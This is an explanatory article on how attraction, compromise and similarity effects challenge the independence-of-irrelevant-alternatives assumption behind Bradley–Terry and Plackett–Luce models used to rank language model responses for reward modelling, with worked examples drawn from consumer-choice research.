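# Attraction, compromise and similarity effects when ranking several model responses

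## What does it mean for a third response to be irrelevant?

The attraction, compromise and similarity effects are patterns in which adding an option changes how people divide their choices among the existing ones. Psychologists and consumer researchers first described them for ordinary goods. A shopper who leans towards one of two cameras may lean towards the other when a third is added, sometimes even when hardly anyone buys the third. The same could happen when people and programs compare several language model answers to one prompt, and developers use the results of these comparisons to train and grade models. The standard mathematics for such comparisons treats a third answer as irrelevant to the choice between the other two. "Irrelevant" can mean at least three things, and a judge can satisfy one of them while violating another.

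### Preference data and reward models

Preference data start from a prompt, such as a user's question to a chatbot. One or more language models write two or more responses, and a judge picks the best one or ranks them all. The menu is the set of responses that the judge sees together in one judgment. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) represents each record as a set of alternative messages plus the one that somebody chose. The set usually has two members, but some projects ask annotators to choose from a longer list or to rank it.

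The judge may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted to score, compare or rank responses. Xu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of human annotators, showing it two or four responses at a time and asking it to pick the best.

Judges can't evaluate every text a model might produce, so developers fit a reward model to the judgments they have. This is usually a neural network that takes the prompt and a single response and returns a number, the reward. It scores each response independently of the others on the menu. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then tunes the language model towards responses with high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a method that skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the judgments, using the same formulas for how judges choose.

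### From strengths to choices and rankings

Those formulas turn one number per response into the probability of a judgment. For two responses the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Each response has a fixed positive strength $v$, and the probability that response T beats response C is

$$P(T \text{ beats } C)=\frac{v_T}{v_T+v_C}.$$

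A reward $r$ is the logarithm of a strength, so $v=e^{r}$, and the probability depends only on the difference $r_T-r_C$. Adding five to every reward therefore changes no prediction. Reward models for language models take this form, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the statistics. The same formula also ranks whole language models, in which case each model has a strength and each comparison is between one response from each of two models.

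Fitting adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose the current rewards give T a two-thirds chance against C. If the judge picked T, the penalty for that record is $-\ln(2/3)$, about 0.41. If the judge picked C, it is $-\ln(1/3)$, about 1.10, and the next adjustment lowers T's reward relative to C's.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave a rule for menus of any size. Under Luce's rule, the probability of choosing T from a menu $M$ is its share of the total strength on offer:

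$$P(T\mid M)=\frac{v_T}{\sum_{j\in M}v_j}.$$

With two responses, the Luce choice rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that economists use the same rule as the multinomial logit model, and neuroscientists and psychologists use it as the softmax function.

A ranking holds more information than a choice, and the Plackett–Luce model covers it by repeating Luce's rule from the top down. The judge picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of what remains, and carries on until the list runs out. For the ranking $1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K$ this gives

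$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{v_k}{v_k+v_{k+1}+\dots+v_K}.$$

The denominator shrinks at each stage as responses leave the pool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends reward models of this kind for training methods that generate and rank several responses per prompt, and *Direct Preference Optimization* includes a version of its method for users who rank $K$ answers. The top-down procedure is an additional assumption about judges. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen, in *A new axiomatization of Luce’s model of choice and ranking*, note that Luce needed a Ranking Postulate as well as his axiom about choices to derive Plackett–Luce.

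Take three responses: T with strength 2, and C and D with strength 1 each. (The letters stand for target, competitor and decoy. The decoy is the added option, the target is the response it might help, and the competitor is the target's rival.) When the menu holds only T and C, a judge who follows Luce's rule picks T with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. Add D, and the shares become 1/2 for T, 1/4 for C and 1/4 for D. If the judge ranks all three, Plackett–Luce gives these probabilities:

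| Ranking, best first | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| T, C, D | 2/4 × 1/2 | 1/4 |
| T, D, C | 2/4 × 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C, T, D | 1/4 × 2/3 | 1/6 |
| C, D, T | 1/4 × 1/3 | 1/12 |
| D, T, C | 1/4 × 2/3 | 1/6 |
| D, C, T | 1/4 × 1/3 | 1/12 |

### Three senses of "irrelevant"

In the example, D took a quarter of the choices, lowering T's probability from 2/3 to 1/2 and C's from 1/3 to 1/4, but T remained twice as likely to be chosen as C. D is "irrelevant" in the sense that adding it doesn't change this ratio, even though it changes both probabilities. The general property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, and it holds when the ratio of two options' choice probabilities is the same in every menu that contains both. Luce's rule satisfies IIA because the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels and leaves $v_T/v_C$.

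The converse also holds. Luce started from his Choice Axiom, under which the probability of choosing T from a large menu equals the probability that the choice falls in a smaller menu containing T, times the probability of choosing T when only the smaller menu is offered. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, set out the equivalence between this axiom and constant odds. They also restate Luce's theorem that, if every option has some chance of being chosen in every pair, the axiom holds exactly when fixed strengths exist that reproduce all the choice probabilities. So a developer who gives each response one strength and applies Luce's rule to menus of several sizes has assumed IIA in full. Fang and colleagues write that critics often call this assumption too restrictive, but people make it because it keeps the mathematics manageable.

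Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name in voting theory holds the alternatives fixed and varies the voters' preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes it as requiring that society's ordering of two alternatives depend only on how individuals order those two. Luce's condition applies to the choice probabilities of a single judge or a pool of judges, whose preferences stay fixed while the set of available alternatives changes.

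Regularity is a much weaker condition, requiring only that adding an option never raises the probability that the judge chooses an existing one. Luce's rule satisfies it because a new response adds a positive amount to the denominator and doesn't change the numerator. In the example, T's probability fell from 2/3 to 1/2, and C's from 1/3 to 1/4.

Regularity can hold where IIA fails, even when every judge chooses consistently. Suppose six judges each have a fixed private ranking of the three responses. Two rank them C, T, D; two rank them D, T, C; one ranks them T, C, D; and one ranks them T, D, C. When offered only T and C, four of the six pick T, the same 2/3 as before. When offered all three, two judges pick each response. The odds of T over C drop from 2:1 to 1:1, so IIA fails, but no response gains votes when another is added. A judge with a fixed ranking who picks T from all three prefers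 T to both of the others, so they would also pick T from either pair that includes it. The same is true of C and D, so any mixture of such judges satisfies regularity.

Preference datasets pool many annotators, so a shift in the odds between T and C after D is added may reflect only the mix of tastes among them. But no mix of people with stable rankings can produce a rise in T's share, so if that share rises, something about the comparison itself must have changed.

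The third property is about rankings. The order of two responses is menu-independent if the probability that a judge ranks one above the other does not depend on what else is in the menu. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, treat models with this property as a separate class, more general than Plackett–Luce. The class is more general because the order of two responses can be menu-independent even when first choices violate IIA. This happens with the six judges, whose first choices violate IIA although four of them rank T above C with or without D on the list.

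Plackett–Luce has the property too, which is less obvious from the formula. In the table above, T stands above C in the first, second and fifth rows, and 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 2/3. That is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability for the two alone. To see why it always works, follow the judge down the list to the first moment when either T or C gets picked. Both were still in the pool at that moment, so the odds between them were $v_T$ to $v_C$, no matter how many other responses had already gone or were still waiting. Hence

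$$P(T \text{ ranks above } C\mid M)=\frac{v_T}{v_T+v_C}\quad\text{for every menu } M \text{ that contains both.}$$

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) proves the same thing with clocks. Each response gets a clock that rings after an exponentially distributed random time, with a rate equal to the response's strength, and the order of the rings is the ranking. This gives the Plackett–Luce probabilities. T comes before C exactly when T's clock rings before C's, and D's clock doesn't affect which of those two rings first. More generally, if a ranking follows Plackett–Luce, the order of any subset of its items also follows Plackett–Luce with the same strengths, as *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes.

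A judge can satisfy IIA in first choices and still produce an order that depends on the menu, if the rest of the ranking comes about in some other way. Suppose the first-choice probabilities are the same as in the example (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), but the judge always puts C second when D comes first. T then ranks above C only when T comes first, which is half the time, against two-thirds when T and C are alone. First choices still follow Luce's rule in every menu, so an analyst who records only winners will miss the effect of D on the lower part of the ranking.

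If T ranks first among three responses, it must rank above C. So if the order of T and C is menu-independent, T's chance of coming first among three can be at most its chance of beating C alone. A decoy that raises T's first-place share above its two-way share therefore violates all three properties, at least when the judge's first choice is also the top of the judge's ranking.

### Why pairs alone never show the problem

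Every property above compares a judgment in one menu with a judgment in another. If every judge saw exactly two responses, the dataset may contain thousands of judgments each of T against C, T against D and C against D, but none of T against C with D also on the screen. It therefore can't show whether adding D changes how judges choose between T and C. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm make the same point when they call Luce's Choice Axiom "vacuous" for binary choice.

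More data of the same kind will not help, because very different judges can produce the same preference rates for every pair. The table compares the strengths 2, 1 and 1 with the six judges from before and a second panel of six. In the second panel, two judges rank T > C > D, two rank T > D > C, one ranks C > D > T and one ranks D > C > T.

| Judges | T beats C | T beats D | C beats D | T first among all three |
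|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule, strengths 2, 1, 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First panel of six | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Second panel of six | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

A Bradley–Terry model fits the pairs in each row perfectly and recovers the same strengths every time. Luce's rule then predicts that T will win half the time in the menu of three, which is right for the first row and wrong for the other two. All three rows assume judges with well-behaved preferences. If judges react to the decoy itself, T's share in the menu of three could be anything, including more than 2/3, even with the same three columns of pairs.

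The psychologist John Yellott reached a related result. He studied models, descended from L. L. Thurstone's work in the 1920s, in which each object has a fixed value plus a random disturbance and the chooser takes the object with the largest total. If the disturbance follows a double exponential distribution, the model yields Luce's rule in every menu. Yellott (1977) showed in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that some other distributions give exactly the same probabilities for pairs, but only the double exponential yields Luce's rule once the experiment also includes choices among three objects.

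Pairs can still expose a different fault. If fixed strengths exist, the product of the probabilities around a loop (T beats C, C beats D, D beats T) must equal the product around the same loop in reverse. In every row of the table both products are 1/9, so all three sets of judges pass. Judges whose preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, would fail, and Bradley–Terry would be the wrong model for them. But passing this test doesn't show whether a third response affects the choice between the other two. Testing that requires larger menus that overlap with the others in the right way, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm work out which collections of menus are enough to make Luce's rule testable.

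This is partly good news for the common practice of training on pairs. Xu and colleagues trace several failures of RLHF to IIA, but in ordinary reward learning and direct preference optimisation those failures arise only when menus hold more than two responses. A reward model trained on pairs and used only to compare pairs does not rely on the part of Luce's rule that may be false.

Some pairs, however, come from longer rankings. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) describes rank-breaking, in which an analyst extracts pairs from a ranking and treats each one as a separate comparison. This works under Plackett–Luce because of IIA. If T has strength 2 and C has strength 1, T ranks above C with probability 2/3 whether the menu has two responses or nine. Even then, the extracted pairs are not independent of one another. If a third response, D, also has strength 1, T beats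 both rivals with probability 1/2, but multiplying the two pairwise probabilities gives 4/9. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* also warns against this mistake. If judges do react to the menu, "T above C" with D on the list and "T above C" without it measure different quantities, and an analyst who stores only the extracted pairs can't tell which is which.

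## What are the attraction, compromise and similarity effects?

Under Luce's rule, only a response's strength matters, and strength is a single number. The attraction, compromise and similarity effects depend on how an added option compares with each of the other two on particular attributes, which that number leaves out. Adding an option that is plainly worse than one of the two tends to help that one, while adding a near-copy that is just as good tends to hurt the one it resembles.

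### A map with two attributes

Researchers usually describe each option by two attributes and plot it as a point, with one attribute on each axis. For a beer, these might be price and a quality rating. Model responses don't come with such labels, but they can be compared on accuracy of detail and brevity, which often conflict. These can be roughly measured by counting the correct details in each response (day, month, year and every name count separately) and its words.

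Suppose a user asks when people first landed on the Moon. The menu starts with T and C, and the experimenter adds one of the other three responses.

| Role | Response | Correct details | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, T | On 20 July 1969, when Apollo 11 landed Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin there. | 6 | 14 |
| Competitor, C | In July 1969. | 2 | 3 |
| Attraction decoy | That happened on 20 July 1969, which was the day when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon with Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin on board. | 6 | 25 |
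| Compromise decoy | At 20:17 UTC on 20 July 1969, when Apollo 11's Eagle landed Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin in the Sea of Tranquility, with Michael Collins in orbit. | 10 | 27 |
| Similarity decoy | During July 1969. | 2 | 3 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. T has more detail than C, and C is shorter than T, so neither dominates the other. Now give each option a position on the map, with higher numbers for better values, so that brevity goes up as the word count goes down. T is at $(t_1,t_2)$ and C at $(c_1,c_2)$, with $t_1>c_1$ and $t_2<c_2$. An experimenter who wants to favour T can put the decoy, at $(d_1,d_2)$, in any of these places:

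| Effect | Place of the decoy | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Where T dominates it and C does not | $c_1<d_1\le t_1$ and $d_2\le t_2$, but not at T itself |
| Compromise | Beyond T, on the side away from C | $d_1>t_1$ and $d_2<t_2$ |
| Similarity | Next to C, and about as attractive as C | $d_1\approx c_1$ and $d_2\approx c_2$ |

*Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects* (Trueblood, Liu and colleagues) uses "target" for the option that each effect traditionally favours. In the similarity effect, the target is the option that the decoy does not resemble.

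### Attraction

The attraction effect is a rise in T's share when the menu gains an option that T dominates but C does not. The 25-word response about the Moon landing has the same six details as T but eleven more words, so nobody who cares only about detail and brevity has a reason to prefer it to T. C doesn't dominate it, because it has four more details than C. This relation is called asymmetric dominance.

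Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) first showed the attraction effect in an experiment reported in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, each described by two attributes. In one beer menu, the target cost $1.80 a six-pack and was rated 50 out of 100 for quality, while the competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. The decoy could be worse than the target on the target's weak attribute (here quality), on its strong attribute (price), or on both.

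| Example decoy | How it differs from the $1.80 target | Average gain for targets, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| $1.80, quality 40 | Worse on the weak attribute | 13 |
| $1.80, quality 30 | Much worse on the weak attribute | 13 |
| $2.20, quality 40 | Worse on both | 8 |
| $2.20, quality 50 | Worse on the strong attribute | 4 |

The gains in the table are averages over all six products and come from comparing different groups of students. Overall, the target gained 9.2 points, and its share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. One car's share rose from 44% without a decoy to 66% with one. The decoys took only about 2% of the choices.

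Huber and colleagues also had 93 of the students choose again two weeks later with the decoys removed. The effect was much smaller when measured this way. Targets got 56% of the choices with a decoy and 53% without. The researchers attributed the smaller effect to students repeating their earlier answers. That is plausible, but it means the larger figure comes from comparing different people.

The result mattered because, as late as 1977, Luce described regularity as the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted. Theorists could invent exceptions, such as a 1974 example in which a diner refuses to order the most expensive dish on the menu, so adding an even more expensive one makes the old one acceptable. That example depends on the diner's special rule about menus, but Huber and colleagues found that adding an option could raise another option's share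 with ordinary products and no such rule.

Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989) reproduced the effect with larger shifts. In one choice, students picked between a $1.90 beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 beer with a rating of 75. The cheaper beer's share was 31% when these were the only options. It rose to 43% when the menu also had a $2.20 beer rated 65, and fell to 19% when the third option was instead a $3.10 beer that only the $2.80 beer dominated. Hardly any students chose the third beer in either case.

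The evidence is less clear on how much the decoy's exact position matters. The decoy that lifted the cheap beer to 43% was worse on price, the target's strong attribute. Decoys of this type had worked least well in 1982. In Simonson's car menus, too, the larger gain came from a decoy of this type (39% to 62%, against 61% to 76% for the other car). This is limited evidence, because it covers only two products and the cars started from different shares. Trueblood (2013) found the same order as in 1982 in a very different task, where 53 students picked the largest of three rectangles, with height and width as the attributes. Decoys that were worse on the target's weak dimension had the strongest effect, and those worse on its strong dimension had no reliable effect.

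### Compromise

In the compromise effect, T gains relative to C because an added extreme option makes T the middle one. In the Moon example, the added option is the 27-word response, which has ten correct details. T does not dominate this response, because anyone who wants detail above all would find it the best of the three. But T, which was the longer of the original two, looks moderate next to it.

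Simonson predicted this effect and tested it on 372 students in marketing courses. A typical question offered calculators with 16, 24 or 32 functions and a 3%, 5% or 7% chance of needing repair within two years. The students were told to treat the calculators as otherwise alike. Different students saw different sets of products, so the same product was in the middle for some and at one end for others.

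For example, one of the television sets cost $350 and had a picture rating of 85, and another cost $299 and had a rating of 80. When the third set was better and cost $503, the $350 set was in the middle and took 51% of the choices, against 23% for the $299 set. When the third set was poorer and cost $146, the $299 set was in the middle and took 48%, against 43% for the $350 set. The odds of choosing the $350 set over the $299 set fell from more than two to one to slightly below even.

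Across five types of product, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points larger when it was in the middle, and the increase was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases. The pattern was less clear for one mouthwash, which took 47% of the choices when it was in the middle, but 11% at the end of one menu and 52% at the end of another. Most of these comparisons were between two menus of three options. They show that the odds of choosing one option over another depend on the third, but not that the middle option did better than it would have in a pair.

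Simonson knew that the prediction runs against the similarity effect. The extreme option is closer to T than to C, so if people treat it as a substitute for T, it should take most of its share from T. To reduce this, Simonson placed the added televisions and apartments some way from the existing ones. A response that starts as a rewording of T and gradually gets longer and more detailed would at first compete with T for the same judges and later make T the middle option. None of the definitions gives the distance at which this change happens.

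### Similarity

In the similarity effect, an added option takes its share mainly from the option it resembles. "During July 1969" has the same content and length as C. Judges who like short answers now have two to choose from, while those who prefer T have no new reason to change their minds.

The economist Gerard Debreu described the problem in 1960, in a review of Luce's book, and Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) retell his example in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*. A music lover choosing between a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony and one of the Debussy quartet is more likely to take the Beethoven. The shop then adds a second recording of the Eighth, by the same orchestra under a different conductor. The music lover's Beethoven choices now divide between the two versions, and the Debussy becomes the most likely single choice.

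Suppose the original probabilities were 60% for Beethoven and 40% for Debussy. After the addition, they might be 30% for each Beethoven and 40% for Debussy. Luce's rule cannot give this result. With strengths of 1.5 for each Beethoven and 1 for Debussy, it predicts 37.5% for each Beethoven and 25% for Debussy, raising Beethoven's total from 60% to 75% only because the shop stocks it twice. Transport economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a blue bus. If a red bus with the same route and timetable is added, Luce's rule gives each option a probability of one third, which makes bus travel twice as likely as driving.

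Debreu's music lover was imaginary, but Amos Tversky, who named the similarity effect, tested it on real people in 1972, using three kinds of choice with eight people in each. According to Trueblood, all eight showed the effect when choosing between gambles, six of the eight when choosing between scholarship candidates, and only three of the eight in a perceptual task. These samples are very small by present standards. In Trueblood's own similarity experiment, 69% of 62 students showed the effect with rectangles.

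Some of this evidence comes from individuals, which matters because a group of people with different but stable tastes can produce the same pattern. Rieskamp and colleagues give the example of a car market where half of the buyers care mostly about price and half about comfort. If a second cheap car is added, the two cheap cars will split the buyers who care about price, and the luxury car's share won't change.

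### Which property each effect breaks

The figures below assume that a judge, or a pool of judges, splits evenly between T and C, which keeps the arithmetic simple. They are invented, but each row shows the typical pattern of its effect.

| Effect | T and C alone | T, C and decoy together | Odds of T to C with the decoy | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 50, 50 | 60, 38, 2 | 1.58 to 1 | Fails | Fails |
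| Compromise | 50, 50 | 45, 35, 20 | 1.29 to 1 | Fails | Holds |
| Similarity | 50, 50 | 50, 25, 25 | 2 to 1 | Fails | Holds |

IIA fails in every row because the odds of T to C were 1 to 1 before the decoy was added and changed afterward. Regularity fails only in the attraction row, where T's share rises. In the compromise row T's share falls by five points, so "gain" here means a gain relative to C. If the extreme option had drawn its 20% equally from T and C, as Luce's rule requires, each would have been left with 40%.

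If the judges' first choice is the top of their ranking, the attraction row also rules out a menu-independent order of T and C, because T's share of first places is now above its share in the pair. The similarity row is compatible with such an order. Half of the judges may rank T above both short answers and half below both, whether or not the copy is on the list, and adding the copy changes only how first places are divided.

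Stable private rankings could produce the compromise row, but they would have to be strange. When the extreme response is removed, the 20% who chose it must pick again, and the figures only work if 5 of those 20 points go to T and 15 go to C. Most of the people who wanted the longest, most detailed answer would then be taking the three-word answer as their second choice. If they had moved to the nearest remaining response instead, T would have beaten C by 65 to 35 in the pair. So even though regularity holds, a compromise effect of this kind is hard to explain by a mix of ordinary tastes.

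Whether regularity fails depends on the decoy's own popularity as well as on the shift between T and C. Let $s$ be T's share when only T and C are on the menu. After the decoy arrives, let $d$ be the decoy's share and $s'$ be T's share of the choices that still go to T or C. T's new share of all choices is $(1-d)s'$, so regularity fails for T when

$$(1-d)\,s' > s.$$

In the compromise row, $s'$ is 45/80, or 0.5625, and $d$ is 0.2, so T gets 45% of the choices. If the extreme response had taken only 5% of the choices and the odds between T and C had been the same, T would have had about 53%, which violates regularity. The table therefore gives the usual verdict for each effect, but a compromise effect can also violate regularity when the extreme response is rarely chosen.

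Some researchers use IIA for a weaker condition than constant odds. Rieskamp and colleagues note that psychologists usually test whether the order of two options stays the same, rather than whether their exact ratio does. Violations of the weak version are more striking because people switch which option they favour. The music lover's choices violate both versions, since they favour Beethoven in the pair and Debussy among the three. A drop in the odds from 3:1 to 2:1 violates only the strong version, but Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models assume that version.

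### Phantom decoys and repulsion

The added option may affect the choice even if nobody can choose it. A phantom decoy is an option that people see described but cannot have, like a sold-out flight. Simonson used phantoms in two of the products because an unavailable option can't take any share from its neighbour.

For one product, a calculator battery, students chose between one that lasts 12 hours, with a 2% chance of corrosion, and one that lasts 14 hours, with a 4% chance. The 12-hour battery was chosen by 66% of students when the menu also described an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk of corrosion, but by only 40% when it described an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6% risk. Students also chose between two apartments, and describing an unavailable third raised the share who chose the one that became the middle option from 50% to 66%.

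If the menu includes every option shown, the apartment result is another example of a compromise effect that violates regularity. With a phantom, $d$ is zero, so any change in the split between T and C must raise one of them above its earlier share. Huber and colleagues made the same point about dominated decoys that nobody picks. They added that such violations would be of little interest if they went in no particular direction, so they predicted in advance that the target would gain.

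Judges of model responses may also see phantoms, such as a reference answer shown next to two candidates when the judge is asked which candidate is better. Simonson's phantoms were extreme options that beat the available ones on one attribute and lost on the other. A good reference answer may be better than both candidates in every way, so any effect might go in a different direction.

Sometimes a dominated decoy lowers the share of the option that dominates it. This is called the repulsion effect, and it is the reverse of the attraction effect. With the same even split as before, the result might be 42% for T, 56% for C and 2% for the decoy. This also breaks regularity, but now C's share rises instead of T's. Repulsion can look like a similarity effect, because in both cases the option nearest to the decoy loses share. But a similarity decoy takes many of the lost choices itself, while in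 repulsion nearly all of them go to the rival.

Trueblood and colleagues describe both null and reversed effects, some of them brought about merely by changing how the options are arranged on a screen. They measure the direction with a ratio called the relative choice share of the target. The experimenter shows two menus, one with a decoy that favours X and one with a decoy that favours Y, so that each option is the target once. The ratio is

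$$\text{RST}=\frac{\text{choices of the target in both menus}}{\text{choices of the target or the competitor in both menus}},$$

with choices expressed as shares of each menu. Above 0.5 the effect has its usual direction, and below 0.5 it is reversed. For Simonson's batteries the two target shares are 66% and 60% and the two competitor shares are 34% and 40%, so the ratio is 126/200, or 0.63. Using both menus stops a general liking for one option from passing as an effect of the decoy. The ratio leaves out the pair on its own, however, so it can't show whether regularity failed.

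### Responses with more than two attributes

Even with simple products, the same added option can fit the definitions of both the attraction and compromise effects. Huber and colleagues imagined a shop with camel hair jackets at $100 and $150, where the $150 jacket sells badly until the shop adds one at $250. They offered this as a case of near-dominance, in which the $150 jacket is an easy choice over the $250 one. But the $150 jacket is also now the middle option, so a reader of Simonson would call the result a compromise effect. Simonson suggests that the difference is a matter of degree, and that the added option works more as an attraction decoy the closer it is to the target and the more clearly inferior it is. In a 1983 study by Huber and Puto that used such in-between options, participants described the favoured option as "safe" and a "compromise".

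Written answers make the problem much worse, because they have many attributes and nobody has listed them for the judge. In the Moon landing example, T dominates the 25-word response if only detail and brevity count. But the 25-word response is a complete sentence and T is a fragment, so a judge who likes complete sentences has a reason to choose the 25-word response. For that judge, it is a close substitute for T because it contains all the same facts, and it may take some of T's share of choices, as a similarity decoy would.

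Now suppose the judge weighs brevity against how much each response reads like a full reply. C is the shortest and most abrupt, the 25-word response is the longest and fullest, and T is between them on both. This makes the added 25-word response a compromise decoy. If the judge just prefers longer answers, the 25-word response dominates T, and T becomes the decoy. The prediction for T changes from a gain to a loss even though the text is the same in every case.

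Judges may also fail to notice that one response dominates another. Huber and colleagues expected the effect of dominance to weaken as options gain more attributes or menus gain more options, because dominance becomes harder to recognise. Their own results support this only weakly. Decoys that were worse than the target on both attributes, which required the reader to check two numbers, gained the target 8 points, against 13 for decoys that were worse only on the target's weak attribute, and the difference was not statistically significant. With two paragraphs of prose, a judge might have to compare a wrong date in one with an extra caveat in the other.

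An experimenter can partly check whether judges see the added response as inferior to T by asking them to compare just those two. If they almost never choose the added response, they are treating it as inferior, whatever attributes they have in mind. If a fifth of them choose it, the experimenter's two-attribute map has left out something those judges care about, and a change in T's share could come from attraction, compromise or substitution.

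## Why would an added option change a comparison between two others?

An added option can change how often people choose each of the other two without changing what anyone thinks of them. It can also change how people value those two. Most explanations of the attraction, compromise and similarity effects rest on one of these ideas, and few predict all three effects.

| Explanation | Main idea | Effects it predicts |
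|---|---|---|
| Mixed tastes | Near-copies split the votes of the people who like them | Similarity |
| Elimination by aspects | People drop options that lack some feature, one feature at a time | Similarity |
| Perceived range | A very poor option makes other gaps look smaller | Attraction |
| Trade-off contrast | Other options show whether a price is a good one | Attraction |
| Aversion to disadvantages | People count disadvantages more heavily than advantages | Attraction, compromise |
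| Justification | People pick the option they can best defend | Attraction, compromise |
| Multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator | Comparisons between similar options carry more weight | All three |
| Inference about value | Beating another option is evidence of quality | All three |

### Mixed tastes

Xu and colleagues give an example with three messages, "dog", "cat" and "feline", as possible guesses at a person's favourite pet. Half of the people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. When the only options are "dog" and "cat", each gets half of the choices. If we add "feline", the dog lovers still choose "dog", but the cat lovers now have two equally good answers and pick one at random. "Dog" then gets 1/2 of the choices, and "cat" and "feline" get 1/4 each. The odds of "dog" to "cat" change from 1:1 to 2:1, although nobody's preferences have changed.

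If the same people rank all three messages, the dog lovers put "dog" first, the cat lovers put it last, and everyone orders the two words for cats at random.

| Ranking, best first | Share of people | Is "dog" above "cat"? |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat, feline | 1/4 | Yes |
| dog, feline, cat | 1/4 | Yes |
| cat, feline, dog | 1/4 | No |
| feline, cat, dog | 1/4 | No |

"Dog" ranks above "cat" half the time, as it did in the pair. A Plackett–Luce model with strengths of 2, 1 and 1 would match the first choices but predict that "dog" ranks above "cat" two-thirds of the time.

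The result holds for any mix of stable tastes. If $\pi(\rho)$ is the share of people whose private ranking is $\rho$, then

$$P(T \text{ ranks above } C\mid M)=\sum_{\rho:\,T \text{ above } C}\pi(\rho),$$

and the menu $M$ does not appear on the right-hand side. The people can even change their minds from day to day, provided that the menu has no influence on which ranking they hold. So if one random half of a group puts T above C 50% of the time without a decoy, and the other half does so 60% of the time with one, a mix of tastes can't be the reason (chance aside). First choices give such clear evidence only when an option's share rises. Complete rankings can give it even when every share falls.

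The test has two weaknesses. A decoy that draws some judges towards T and pushes equally many away leaves the overall order unchanged, so an unchanged order doesn't prove that each judge ignored the decoy. Longer lists may also make judges careless. If 80% of judges prefer T to C, but a fifth of all judges rank at random when there are three responses, T will rank above C only 74% of the time. This drop doesn't depend on where the decoy lies relative to T and C.

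### Elimination by aspects

Tversky explained the similarity effect by proposing that people choose by elimination. They check one feature, drop every option that lacks it, and repeat with other features until one option is left. The BehavioralEconomics.com entry *Elimination by aspects* gives the example of a traveller who first rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then those too far from the beach. In Tversky's theory, the order of the features is partly random, but more important features are more likely to come first.

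Suppose a judge of the Moon landing answers is equally likely to start with "has at least six details" or "has under five words". If T and C are the only options, each wins half the time. When "During July 1969", the near-copy of C, is added, T still wins whenever the judge starts with detail. When the judge starts with length, T is eliminated and the two short answers split the wins equally. T still wins 50% of the time, while C falls from 50% to 25% and the near-copy gets the other 25%, which is the similarity effect.

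Adding a dominated decoy leaves T and C level under this procedure. The decoy has six details, as T does, but at 25 words it lacks a third feature, "has under 20 words", which T and C both have. A judge who starts with detail eliminates C, and T then beats the decoy on length. A judge who starts with "under 20 words" eliminates only the decoy, leaving the original pair, and a judge who starts with "under five words" chooses C.

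Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote point out in *The Multiattribute Linear Ballistic Accumulator Model of Context Effects in Multialternative Choice* that elimination by aspects always obeys regularity. It does so for the same reason that mixed tastes do. A judge who settled the order of features before seeing the options would in effect have a fixed ranking, so the theory amounts to a mix of tastes within one judge.

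It also tends to predict the reverse of the compromise effect. Suppose the judge is equally likely to start with any of four features: at least six details, at least ten details, under 20 words or under five words. When the 27-word response, which has ten details, is added, it and C each win 3/8 of the time and T wins 1/4, so T's odds against C fall from 1:1 to 2:3. T, the middle option, does worse because it is never the only response with a given feature.

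### Values that depend on the comparison

To explain attraction and compromise, a theory has to let the value people place on an option depend on what they compare it with. Choices between pairs of gambles already suggest that it does. In an experiment that Rieskamp and colleagues describe, people preferred a 29% chance of $3 to a 5% chance of $17.50 in 59% of choices, and preferred that 5% chance of $17.50 to a 9% chance of $9.70 in 72% of choices. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these two figures predicts that people would choose the 29% chance of $3 over the 9% chance of $9.70 about 79% of the time, but they did so only 51% of the time. The proposed explanation is that 5% and 9% look alike, so people comparing those two gambles concentrate on the prizes, which differ a lot.

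One early explanation of the attraction effect is that the decoy widens the range of values, which makes the target's disadvantage look smaller. In the 1982 beer menu, the target had a quality rating of 50 and the competitor 70, so the 20-point gap covered the whole range. Adding a decoy rated 40 reduces the gap to two-thirds of the range, and a decoy rated 30 reduces it to half. This explanation comes from Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, in which rank also matters. A $2.20 beer adds a step between the $1.80 target and the $2.60 competitor, which makes the competitor seem more expensive.

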